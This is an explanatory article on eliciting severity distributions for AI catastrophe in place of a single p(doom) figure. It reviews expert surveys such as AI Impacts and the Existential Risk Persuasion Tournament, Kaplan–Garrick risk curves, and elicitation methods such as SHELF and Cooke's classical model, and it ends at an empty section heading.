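# Eliciting severity distributions for AI outcomes instead of a single probability of doom

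## What does a single probability of AI doom leave out?

People who study the dangers of AI often summarize their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existentially bad outcome, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and writers in the online rationalist community, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. P(doom) covers only whether such an outcome happens, but harm from AI could be of any size. An accident could kill fifty people, an engineered pandemic could kill a billion, and a machine takeover could kill everyone or leave most people alive under a rule they cannot remove. A single probability doesn't show which of these someone thinks is likely, so two people with the same p(doom) may hold very different beliefs about them.

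### How the number became a public topic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports all three statements.

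Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for fellow senators. Hubinger's figure was neither new nor unusually high for the field, but it reached a new audience. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most people heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. Some commentators rejected the number outright. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described giving such estimates as making up a number. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who offers a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that such estimates are gut feeling.

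Even if the numbers accurately reflect what each person believes, they are probabilities of different things. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about everyone dying, while Marks also allowed for outcomes that are equally bad. Their three posts, all from one evening, also covered different periods: the end of the decade, the next ten years, and the next few years.

### What "doom" has meant

People mean different things by "doom", as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* uses the term for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", and puts that at 2.6%. It gives a separate figure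 of about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two do not overlap, they sum to about 10.6%, roughly four times the essay's p(doom).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an outcome. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has given estimates and warnings about several outcomes. Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported his figure for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. In September 2026, Christiano saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and wrote that most people could die as a result. Chivers (2026) nonetheless covered that statement under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human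 extinction warning*.

Deadlines also get dropped or changed when people repeat an estimate. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades, while Axios gives the same range with no deadline. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restated it a few lines later as "by 2030", perhaps because Coxon had written of the end of the decade. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over four years implies about a 23% chance over ten, so the restatement more than doubles the ten-year risk in Hubinger's minimum figure.

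Careful forecasters avoid these problems by stating the event and the date. But even the best-worded event divides possible futures into only two groups, and its probability doesn't distinguish between the outcomes within each group.

### Severity as a quantity

The alternative is to treat severity, the amount of harm in an outcome, as an uncertain quantity, much as a hydrologist treats the height of next year's worst flood. The simplest scale for AI is the share of humanity that dies within a stated period. A severity distribution is a person's or group's set of probabilities for every level of harm, from none to the worst possible, adding up to 100%.

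An exceedance curve shows the same beliefs in another form. For each amount of harm, it gives the probability that the actual harm will be at least that large. The curve starts at 100%, since harm is certain to be at least zero, and it can only fall or stay level as the amount rises, because any event that kills a billion people also kills a million. A p(doom) that defines doom as a stated number of deaths is one point on this curve. It gives the curve's height at that point but not how fast the curve falls on either side.

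Risk analysts worked this out for nuclear reactors and other hazards long before anyone applied it to AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, started from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it does. The risk, on their definition, is the whole list of triplets:

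$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

To draw the curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the probabilities from the bottom of the list, so that each scenario's total is its own probability plus those of all the worse ones. Plotted against damage, these totals form a staircase. A smooth line through the staircase is the exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call the "risk curve". They took their example from a 1975 study of American reactor safety, which included curves of this kind for deaths from air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters.

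Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick add an entry called "other" for whatever the analyst has not thought of, and insist that it too gets a probability. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. They point out that there is always some evidence about this entry, namely that nothing of the kind has happened yet. For AI that evidence is weak because the record is short and the systems keep changing, so "other" probably needs a large probability.

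### Two experts who agree on 10%

Two experts can give the same probability of doom and still disagree widely about how severe the outcome would be. In a hypothetical example, experts A and B both give a 10% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by some agreed date, and a 90% chance that it kills no one. Expert A thinks humanity would probably survive such a catastrophe, and gives a 9% chance that AI kills 20% of people and a 1% chance that it causes extinction. Expert B gives a 1% chance of the 20% loss and a 9% chance of extinction.

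| Share of humanity lost | A: probability of at least this loss | B: probability of at least this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% | 9% |

A survey that asked only about a tenth of humanity would record perfect agreement. The expected share of humanity lost, which is each loss multiplied by its probability and then summed, is far apart:

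- For A, 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8%.
- For B, 0.01 × 20% + 0.09 × 100% = 9.2%.

In a world of eight billion people, that means about 224 million expected deaths under A and about 736 million under B. The expected loss equals the area under the exceedance curve, so the difference in expected loss is the area between the two curves. They coincide up to a loss of 20%, and above that B's is nine times as high as A's.

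A vague term can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose a third person holds exactly A's beliefs but uses "doom" to mean extinction. That person's p(doom) is 1%, while A's is 10%.

Expected loss, which people could report in place of p(doom), is also a single number, and it can be the same for experts who disagree about how likely different outcomes are. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, describes the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences as an often-used definition of risk, before giving Kaplan and Garrick's as the more general one. An expert C who puts 14% on the loss of 20% of humanity and nothing on extinction has an expected loss of 2.8%, the same as A's. Yet C thinks a catastrophe is more likely than A does, and thinks extinction is impossible.

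Kaplan and Garrick objected to the multiplication because it equates an unlikely large disaster with a likely small one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". For them risk is probability *and* consequence, and one number is "not a big enough concept" to convey it. When two curves cross, as A's and C's do, neither risk is simply the larger. Kaplan and Garrick show how to rank them anyway, by deciding how bad each level of harm is and taking a weighted average, but they warn that this throws away a great deal of information. The average also mixes what a person believes will happen with how much that person minds. Later risk analysts have mostly kept the distribution. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the 1981 paper and describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

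A single probability can still be useful. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives needs only the last row of the table, which a clearly worded probability of extinction supplies. Problems arise when listeners care about the other rows, or when the speaker has given the probability for a different row without saying so.

Deaths are also only one kind of harm. An AI takeover that kills nobody scores zero on a scale of deaths, although many who use the word "doom" would count it. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage at once, which turns the curve into a surface. In their example of accidents on trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, the chance per shipment is about 12 in a million that at least one person receives at least the smallest radiation dose considered, and about 2.6 in a million that at least a thousand people each receive at least a thousand times that dose.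 A surface for AI might have deaths along one axis and loss of self-government along the other, but the method does not determine how to weigh one against the other.

### Three kinds of spread

Discussions of p(doom) include many ranges, but few are severity distributions, which show how one person divides probability among levels of harm. Expert A, for example, assigns 90% to no deaths, 9% to the loss of a fifth of humanity and 1% to extinction. This is a severity distribution even though no one else is involved and A is sure of each figure.

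The spread in different people's p(doom) estimates shows how much they disagree, not how bad any of them expects the outcome to be. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A chart of many such answers can look like a severity distribution, with a hump and a long tail, but its horizontal axis shows probabilities rather than amounts of harm. An average hides even the disagreement, because ten people who each say 10% have the same mean as nine who say 0% and one who says 100%.

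A person may also be unsure of their own probability. Hinton's 10–20% is most naturally read this way, as an unwillingness to give a more exact probability for one event. The lower end should not be read as referring to a mild catastrophe and the upper end to a severe one.

Kaplan and Garrick use a coin to show how to handle this kind of doubt. A person's probability of heads on the next toss is a single number, the average of their distribution over the possible shares of heads in 10,000 tosses. That distribution is wide if the coin might be bent. For a hazard, Kaplan and Garrick imagine running the same course of action many times and counting how often each level of damage occurs. Nobody knows what those counts would be, so the analyst draws several possible curves of frequency against damage and marks each with a degree of confidence.

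Expert A, for example, may think AI systems are equally likely to prove easy or hard to control, and put the chance of extinction at 0.1% if they are easy to control and 1.9% if they are hard. The average is still 1%, and A's severity distribution does not change. The extra detail shows how far A's estimate would move if A learned which view is right. A colleague whose 1% comes from a single settled view would hardly change that estimate. Aven (2010) allows for this difference by adding to the description of a risk the background knowledge and assumptions on which its probabilities depend.

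## How do surveys of AI experts turn degrees of harm into yes or no?

Many of the probabilities people quote about AI catastrophe come from expert surveys, which can lose information about severity in two ways. Some surveys ask only whether harm will cross a threshold. Others ask about degrees of harm, but the people who report the results quote only one category. For example, the often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a median 5% chance of extinction came from one of five answers to a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be, and nobody had asked those researchers about extinction alone.

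### Five bins from good to bad

The format goes back to a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The recipients were participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The 170 who replied had to assume that machines will one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then divided 100 percentage points among five bins for the long-run effect on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

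On average, respondents put 13 points on "on balance bad" and 18 on the worst bin, existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom added the two together, and their abstract gives about a one-in-three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result. The sum hides a disagreement about severity between two groups with nearly equal totals. The philosophy conference's participants put 35 points on the two bad bins, split almost evenly, while the general-intelligence researchers put 36 on them, including 24 on existential catastrophe.

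AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked machine-learning researchers a similar question since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100 points among five kinds of overall long-run impact on humanity. The figures below for the later rounds come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

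| Bin | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

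Each column of means adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so it is a rough severity distribution for the whole group. The 2023 medians don't form a distribution because they add up to only 75%. Going by the 2023 means, the group gave a 27% chance that the impact would be bad on balance or worse, including a 9% chance that it would be extremely bad.

Those are two points on an exceedance curve, but its severity axis has no units. "On balance bad" could cover a lasting rise in unemployment or a war that kills a billion people. Since the question is about overall impact in the long run, a respondent might even put a war followed by centuries of prosperity under "on balance good". The worst bin is also open-ended. Müller and Bostrom labeled theirs with a category, existential catastrophe, but AI Impacts gives only an example, so each respondent has to decide what else is bad enough to belong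 there.

### Every answer at once

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, plotted the 2016 and 2022 answers side by side in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). Each person's answer is a thin column divided into five colours, and the columns are ordered by how much the person put on the worst bin, extremely bad outcomes. The change Grace found most notable was a "big black bar of doom" at one end, as the share of respondents who put at least 50% on that bin rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the worst bin at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more.

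Some of this had reversed by 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of respondents now gave the worst bin a probability of at least 10%, and that the mean probability for that bin had dropped from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in all three rounds, so it showed neither the growth of the pessimistic group nor the later decline. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median doesn't change until the middle respondent moves from one round number to the next.

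In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst bin, so the individual answers also don't sort into optimists and doomsayers. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes. Someone who expects AI to go well and sees a 5% chance of disaster has an ordinary severity distribution, but a survey that asked people whether they were worried about AI would have to count that person as either worried or not.

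### From five bins to "5% extinction"

The familiar headline simplifies these answers in several ways. The writer keeps the worst bin and drops the other four, including "on balance bad", which in 2023 had twice the worst bin's mean probability. The writer then uses the middle respondent's answer to represent everyone's, and replaces the category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" with its example, "human extinction". Usually the writer also omits the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which turns a conditional probability into an unconditional one.

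AI Impacts' own summaries keep the wording of the bin, but some of their headings don't. One section title in the 2024 paper is about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the questions in that section also cover outcomes short of extinction. The Time article *Katja Grace* kept the qualification, referring to "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". IFLScience described 5% as the mean prediction, both in general and for the next 100 years, but it was the median. The mean for the 100-year question was 14.4%. Grace has also had to correct the misreading that 5% of researchers expect disaster. The 5% is the median researcher's probability, and most researchers in the survey gave a probability above zero.

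In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Grace lists the meaning of "extremely bad" as one of the surveys' real weaknesses. Grace also accepts that the phrase "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents have something else in mind.

### What respondents put in the worst bin

AI Impacts added more direct questions in 2022 to find out what respondents did have in mind. Some respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others gave a probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. A third version, added in 2023, put a 100-year limit on the first. Each person saw only one version.

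| 2023 question on extinction or severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise, or might come from a known bias that makes more specific stories seem more probable. The larger 2023 sample gave the same result, with the two means about 2.7 standard errors apart, so noise is now a poor explanation. Still, the effect is smaller than the doubled median suggests. The share of people answering 10% or more rose from 47% in the first row to 51%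 in the second, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

Grace and colleagues noticed that these medians are close to the 5% for the worst bin. They take this as a sign that most of the probability respondents put there is for extinction or comparable disempowerment, not some milder disaster. The means fit this interpretation less well, though it may still be right. Anything as bad as extinction ought to count as extremely bad, so the worst bin should receive at least as much probability as the direct questions. In 2022 the means were nearly equal, at 14% and 15.7%. In 2023 the worst bin had a mean of 9%, against 16.2% for the first direct question. The question with the worst bin also asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should, if anything, have raised that bin's mean.

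One possible explanation is that respondents put fewer points on the extremes when they have to divide 100 points among five labelled bins. Another is that some respondents think humanity could permanently lose its power without the result being extremely bad. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the same group of researchers, in the same survey, gave average probabilities for roughly the same outcome that differed by a factor of almost two.

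None of the direct questions is about extinction alone, either. Grace deliberately chose broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though people survive. The *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody can therefore tell how much of the 5% or 10% is for everyone dying. Grace sees some evidence that the extinction part is small, since several respondents wrote in about other risks, and AI researchers in conversation often seem more worried about things other than extinction. So the surveys support a median of about 5% for outcomes that researchers consider about as bad as extinction, but the median for extinction itself is unknown and could be much lower.

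### Two cut-offs

The questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament already limited severity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, and were rewarded both for forecasting well and for persuading others. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two groups' forecasts barely converged.

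For each danger, forecasters made predictions for two thresholds. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The table shows the median forecasts for the period up to 2100.

| Group and cause | At least a tenth of humanity dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% |
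| AI experts, AI only | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, AI only | 2.1% | 0.38% |

A single question about extinction would have shown an eightfold disagreement between the AI experts and the superforecasters, but not where it came from. Adding even one more threshold helps. The AI experts' median probability for an AI catastrophe is between five and six times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives much closer results, about 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believe, but these suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone.

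The AI experts' median of 3% is also imprecise. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. The interval is wide because few AI experts took part and their answers differed a lot.

Many outcomes fall between the two thresholds or outside them. In a world of eight billion people, the lower threshold is 800 million deaths, so an AI-designed pandemic that killed 700 million, far more than any war in history, would count the same as no harm. Between the thresholds, losing a tenth of humanity counts the same as losing all but 6,000 people. The five-year window excludes slow disasters, such as an AI-driven conflict that killed 1% of the population every year for two decades, because only about 5% would die in any five years. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship that kept its subjects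 alive would not count either. *AI Risk Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2023) quotes The Economist calling a fall below 5,000 survivors "an existential catastrophe", a term that usually covers such a dictatorship too.

Other surveys use different thresholds. In one listed by AI Impacts, 44 people working on long-term AI risk judged whether the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of AI. A permanent dictatorship would meet that threshold, but a pandemic that killed a billion people probably would not if civilization recovered, though the tournament would count it as a catastrophe.

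The bluntest question reduces both severity and probability to yes or no. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey that asked computational linguists whether they agreed that AI decisions might plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. A linguist who put the chance at 2% and called that plausible would have given the same answer as one who put it at 90%.

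### Three cut-offs in 2008

An older and much less formal survey had asked about more levels of harm. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for the chance that various hazards would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. Some of the medians were:

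| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In these rows, the ranking of hazards depends on the threshold. Of the eight hazards in the survey, AI ranked seventh for killing a million people but tied for first for extinction, alongside weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. The natural pandemic fell from second for killing a million people to second from last for extinction. A survey with only one threshold would have produced a single ranking, without showing that a different threshold would change it.

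The medians in the AI row also change unusually little between levels of harm. A single person who gave these answers would believe that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone, but we can't infer that any particular respondent believed this, because each median can come from a different person. The medians do fit a common picture of superintelligent AI, in which it is either kept under control or kills everybody.

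Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. Respondents could name dangers missing from the list, and several named a totalitarian world government.

### Why surveyors keep questions simple

Researchers have reason to keep these surveys short, because experts are busy and paid modestly or not at all, and those willing to sit through a long questionnaire may be the ones who already care about the subject. Müller and Bostrom asked four questions with simple choices to get more replies, but still heard from only 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 survey to 12 minutes and had a 21% response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 and had a 15% response rate, which is about normal or better for such a large mailing.

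Clear survey questions are harder to write than short ones. Müller and Bostrom's respondents commented more often on the difficulty of writing good questions about AI than on the difficulty of prediction. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each one means. A threshold such as the death of a tenth of humanity needs little of this testing because it means the same thing to everyone. Later events can also settle whether it was crossed, so researchers can score forecasts about it, which they can't do with forecasts of an "extremely bad" outcome.

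Comparing answers over time also depends on keeping the wording the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, with some definitions changed, and got a median of 2% for the worst bin. The AI Impacts surveys before and after it got 5%. There is no way to tell whether opinion dipped and recovered or the new wording made the difference. AI Impacts has kept its own questions almost identical for this reason. It ran another round in 2024, and when AlexChalk asked on a forum for newer figures (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), Grace replied that the results should be out soon. In June 2026 the *FAQ* still described them as "coming soon", so the 2023 round remains the latest with published results.

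These are good arguments for keeping questions short, stable and well tested, but weaker arguments for asking about only one level of harm. The five-bin question is short, and 97% of respondents in 2023 (2,704 of 2,778) answered it. Bins with stated numbers of deaths would take more thought to fill in, and some people might not answer, though probably not many if there were only five bins. A new question would not have to break the old series either. When AI Impacts wanted to know what "extremely bad" meant, it gave the extra questions to random subsets of respondents and left the original unchanged. It could add a question about amounts of harm in the same way.

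## How is a whole distribution drawn out of an expert, and how are many combined?

Surveys that ask about one or two thresholds leave most of the severity distribution unspecified. To estimate the rest, an analyst asks each expert several linked questions about the same quantity, fits a curve to the answers, and checks that the expert accepts what the curve implies. Engineers began to do this systematically in the 1970s, and analysts have since done it for volcanoes, food poisoning and drug trials. The choice of curve and the rule for combining several experts' curves can each change the probability of an extreme outcome tenfold, even when the experts' answers stay the same.

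### Two ways to ask

An analyst can fix the amounts of harm and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for amounts.

An expert can divide 100 percentage points among fixed ranges of harm, called bins. For AI-caused deaths in some future year, the bins might be "none", "1 to 99", "100 to 9,999" and so on. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes a more visual version, the "roulette method", in which the expert places chips in the bins until the piles form a histogram that looks right. Using chips makes the exercise easier but less precise. With 20 chips, each is worth 5 percentage points, so an expert who gives extinction a 1% chance has to enter either 0% or 5%.

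In the quantile method, the probabilities are set in advance and the expert supplies the death tolls. The expert names the number of deaths that the outcome has a 50% chance of falling below, then does the same for 5% and 95%, or for the quartiles. This avoids a weakness of bins, where the list of ranges can suggest an answer. Someone with no firm view may spread points evenly over the bins listed, so adding two bins at the catastrophic end could raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

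But quantiles can miss a rare disaster. In the earlier example, expert A gave a 90% probability to no deaths, 9% to the loss of a fifth of humanity and 1% to extinction. A's 5% quantile and median are both zero, and the 95% quantile is a fifth of humanity, so these three answers don't show the 1% chance of extinction. The analyst would have to ask for a quantile such as 99.5%, and few people have practice in judging one-in-200 events. A bin labelled "everyone dies" would record the 1% directly. Quantiles work well for something like sea level, which is certain to have some value, but bins or thresholds seem better for a harm that will probably be zero and could be enormous. An MIT panel of 272 experts spread probability over five levels of harm.

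### From three answers to a curve

Suppose an expert is estimating how many people AI accidents and attacks will kill worldwide in 2035. The plausible answers run from a handful to millions, so the analyst uses a logarithmic scale, on which each step is a tenfold increase. Such a scale has no place for zero. If the expert thought there might be no deaths at all, the analyst would ask for that probability first and scale down the rest of the curve to fit. Here the expert is sure there will be some, and gives these answers:

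- 5% quantile: 10 deaths
- median: 1,000 deaths
- 95% quantile: 1,000,000 deaths

The answers put 5% of the probability below 10 deaths, 45% between 10 and 1,000, 45% between 1,000 and a million, and 5% above a million. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the three boundaries are at 1, 3 and 6, so the upper half of the distribution is wider than the lower half. The answers don't determine how the probability is spread inside each range, or how far the top range extends.

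*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes one way to fill the gaps. The analyst extends the scale by a tenth at each end, then spreads the probability evenly within each range. Bamber and colleagues recommend doing this on a logarithmic scale when experts think in orders of magnitude. On that scale, the curve in the example runs from about 3 deaths to about 3.2 million.

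Another way is to fit a smooth bell curve on the logarithmic scale. A single bell has only two adjustable numbers and can't match three lopsided answers, so the analyst joins two half-bells of different widths at the median. Above 1,000 deaths, the probability of at least $n$ deaths is then

$$P(N \ge n) = 1 - \Phi\left(1.645 \cdot \frac{\log_{10} n - 3}{3}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and 1.645 is the value that it exceeds 5% of the time. Putting in a million deaths gives 5%, as it should.

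| At least this many deaths | Even spread | Two half-bells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 73% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 million | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 0% | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 0.05% |

Both curves agree with everything the expert said, but the expected number of deaths is about 160,000 under the even spread and about 2.9 million under the half-bells, even after capping the smooth curve at a world population of eight billion. The eighteenfold gap comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve. When *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* fitted uniform, beta and normal curves to the same set of real experts' judgements, the projections also differed, most of all in the tails.

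The analyst can reduce this problem by asking more questions. Some of these also test whether the expert's answers are coherent, meaning they could all be true together.

- *What is the chance of at least 100,000 deaths?* The answer has to be between 5% and 50%. An expert who says 2% has contradicted the earlier answer about a million deaths.
- *If more than 1,000 people die, what is the chance that more than a million do?* The three quantiles imply 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. An expert who says 1% has to revise something.
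- *Would you rather bet on more than 1,000 deaths or on fewer?* An expert with a clear preference has not given a true median.
- *What is the chance of at least 10 million deaths?* Any answer up to 5% is coherent. But 3% would fit neither curve in the table, and would tell the analyst to draw a heavier tail.

When an expert's answers contradict each other, the expert decides which one to change. The analyst then redraws the curve and reads it back, repeating this until the expert accepts it.

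### Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and the classical model

Even with good questions, elicitation can fail if one expert hasn't looked at the evidence or another defers to the most senior person in the room. Elicitation protocols set out when experts work alone, when they talk to each other and who produces the final distribution. The survey *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) identifies four prominent group protocols.

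**Delphi** is the oldest of these methods. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, often by giving quartiles. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and the process repeats until the answers change little between rounds. Because nobody knows who said what, rank and confidence carry less weight. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since people may move toward the middle of the group just because it is the middle.

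**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines experts' judgements in a meeting. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) explains how the drug company GSK uses it. The experts first get training in probability. Each then gives a private judgement, by quantiles or by chips, and software fits a curve to it. The group looks at the individual curves, discusses why they differ, and works toward a single consensus curve, which the software redraws as they talk. GSK usually has two facilitators, one to run the discussion and one to keep the record and operate the software. The facilitator asks the group what a reasonable outsider would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the consensus curve may not match any expert's own view.

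**IDEA** has elements of both. The name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate (*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, 2025). Experts study the question and make a private first estimate. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to clear up misread questions and share evidence, before making a second private estimate. The coordinator combines the second estimates by formula, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. In IDEA's usual format, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because someone who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the inputs to models of AI risk.

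**The classical model**, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, is the only one of the four built around testing the experts. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes "seed questions" from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
2. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the seed questions and for the questions of real interest.
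3. The analyst scores each expert's *statistical accuracy* on the seed questions. The three quantiles cut the scale into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
4. The analyst scores each expert's *informativeness*, which is higher when the distributions are more concentrated. Without this score, experts could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges.
5. The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight, except that anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all.
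6. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

For the accuracy score, let $s_i$ be the share of true answers that landed in range $i$, $p_i$ the share that should have, and $N$ the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates

$$T = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The score is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would get a $T$ at least this large by bad luck, from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Take 16 seed questions. An expert whose four ranges catch 0, 8, 7 and 1 of the true answers scores about 0.63. If each range catches four, half the truths are outside the expert's 90% intervals, where fewer than two should be, and the score is about 0.001.

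Accuracy affects the final weights far more than informativeness does. In the ice-sheet study, accuracy scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores varied by only a factor of three. The cut-off excludes bad forecasters and also makes stating true beliefs an expert's best long-run strategy.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". Much of the time goes into finding good seed questions. For AI, an analyst could ask about next year's reported incidents or benchmark results, but it is unclear whether experts who do well on these would also do well on questions about mass death.

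### How good are experts' ranges?

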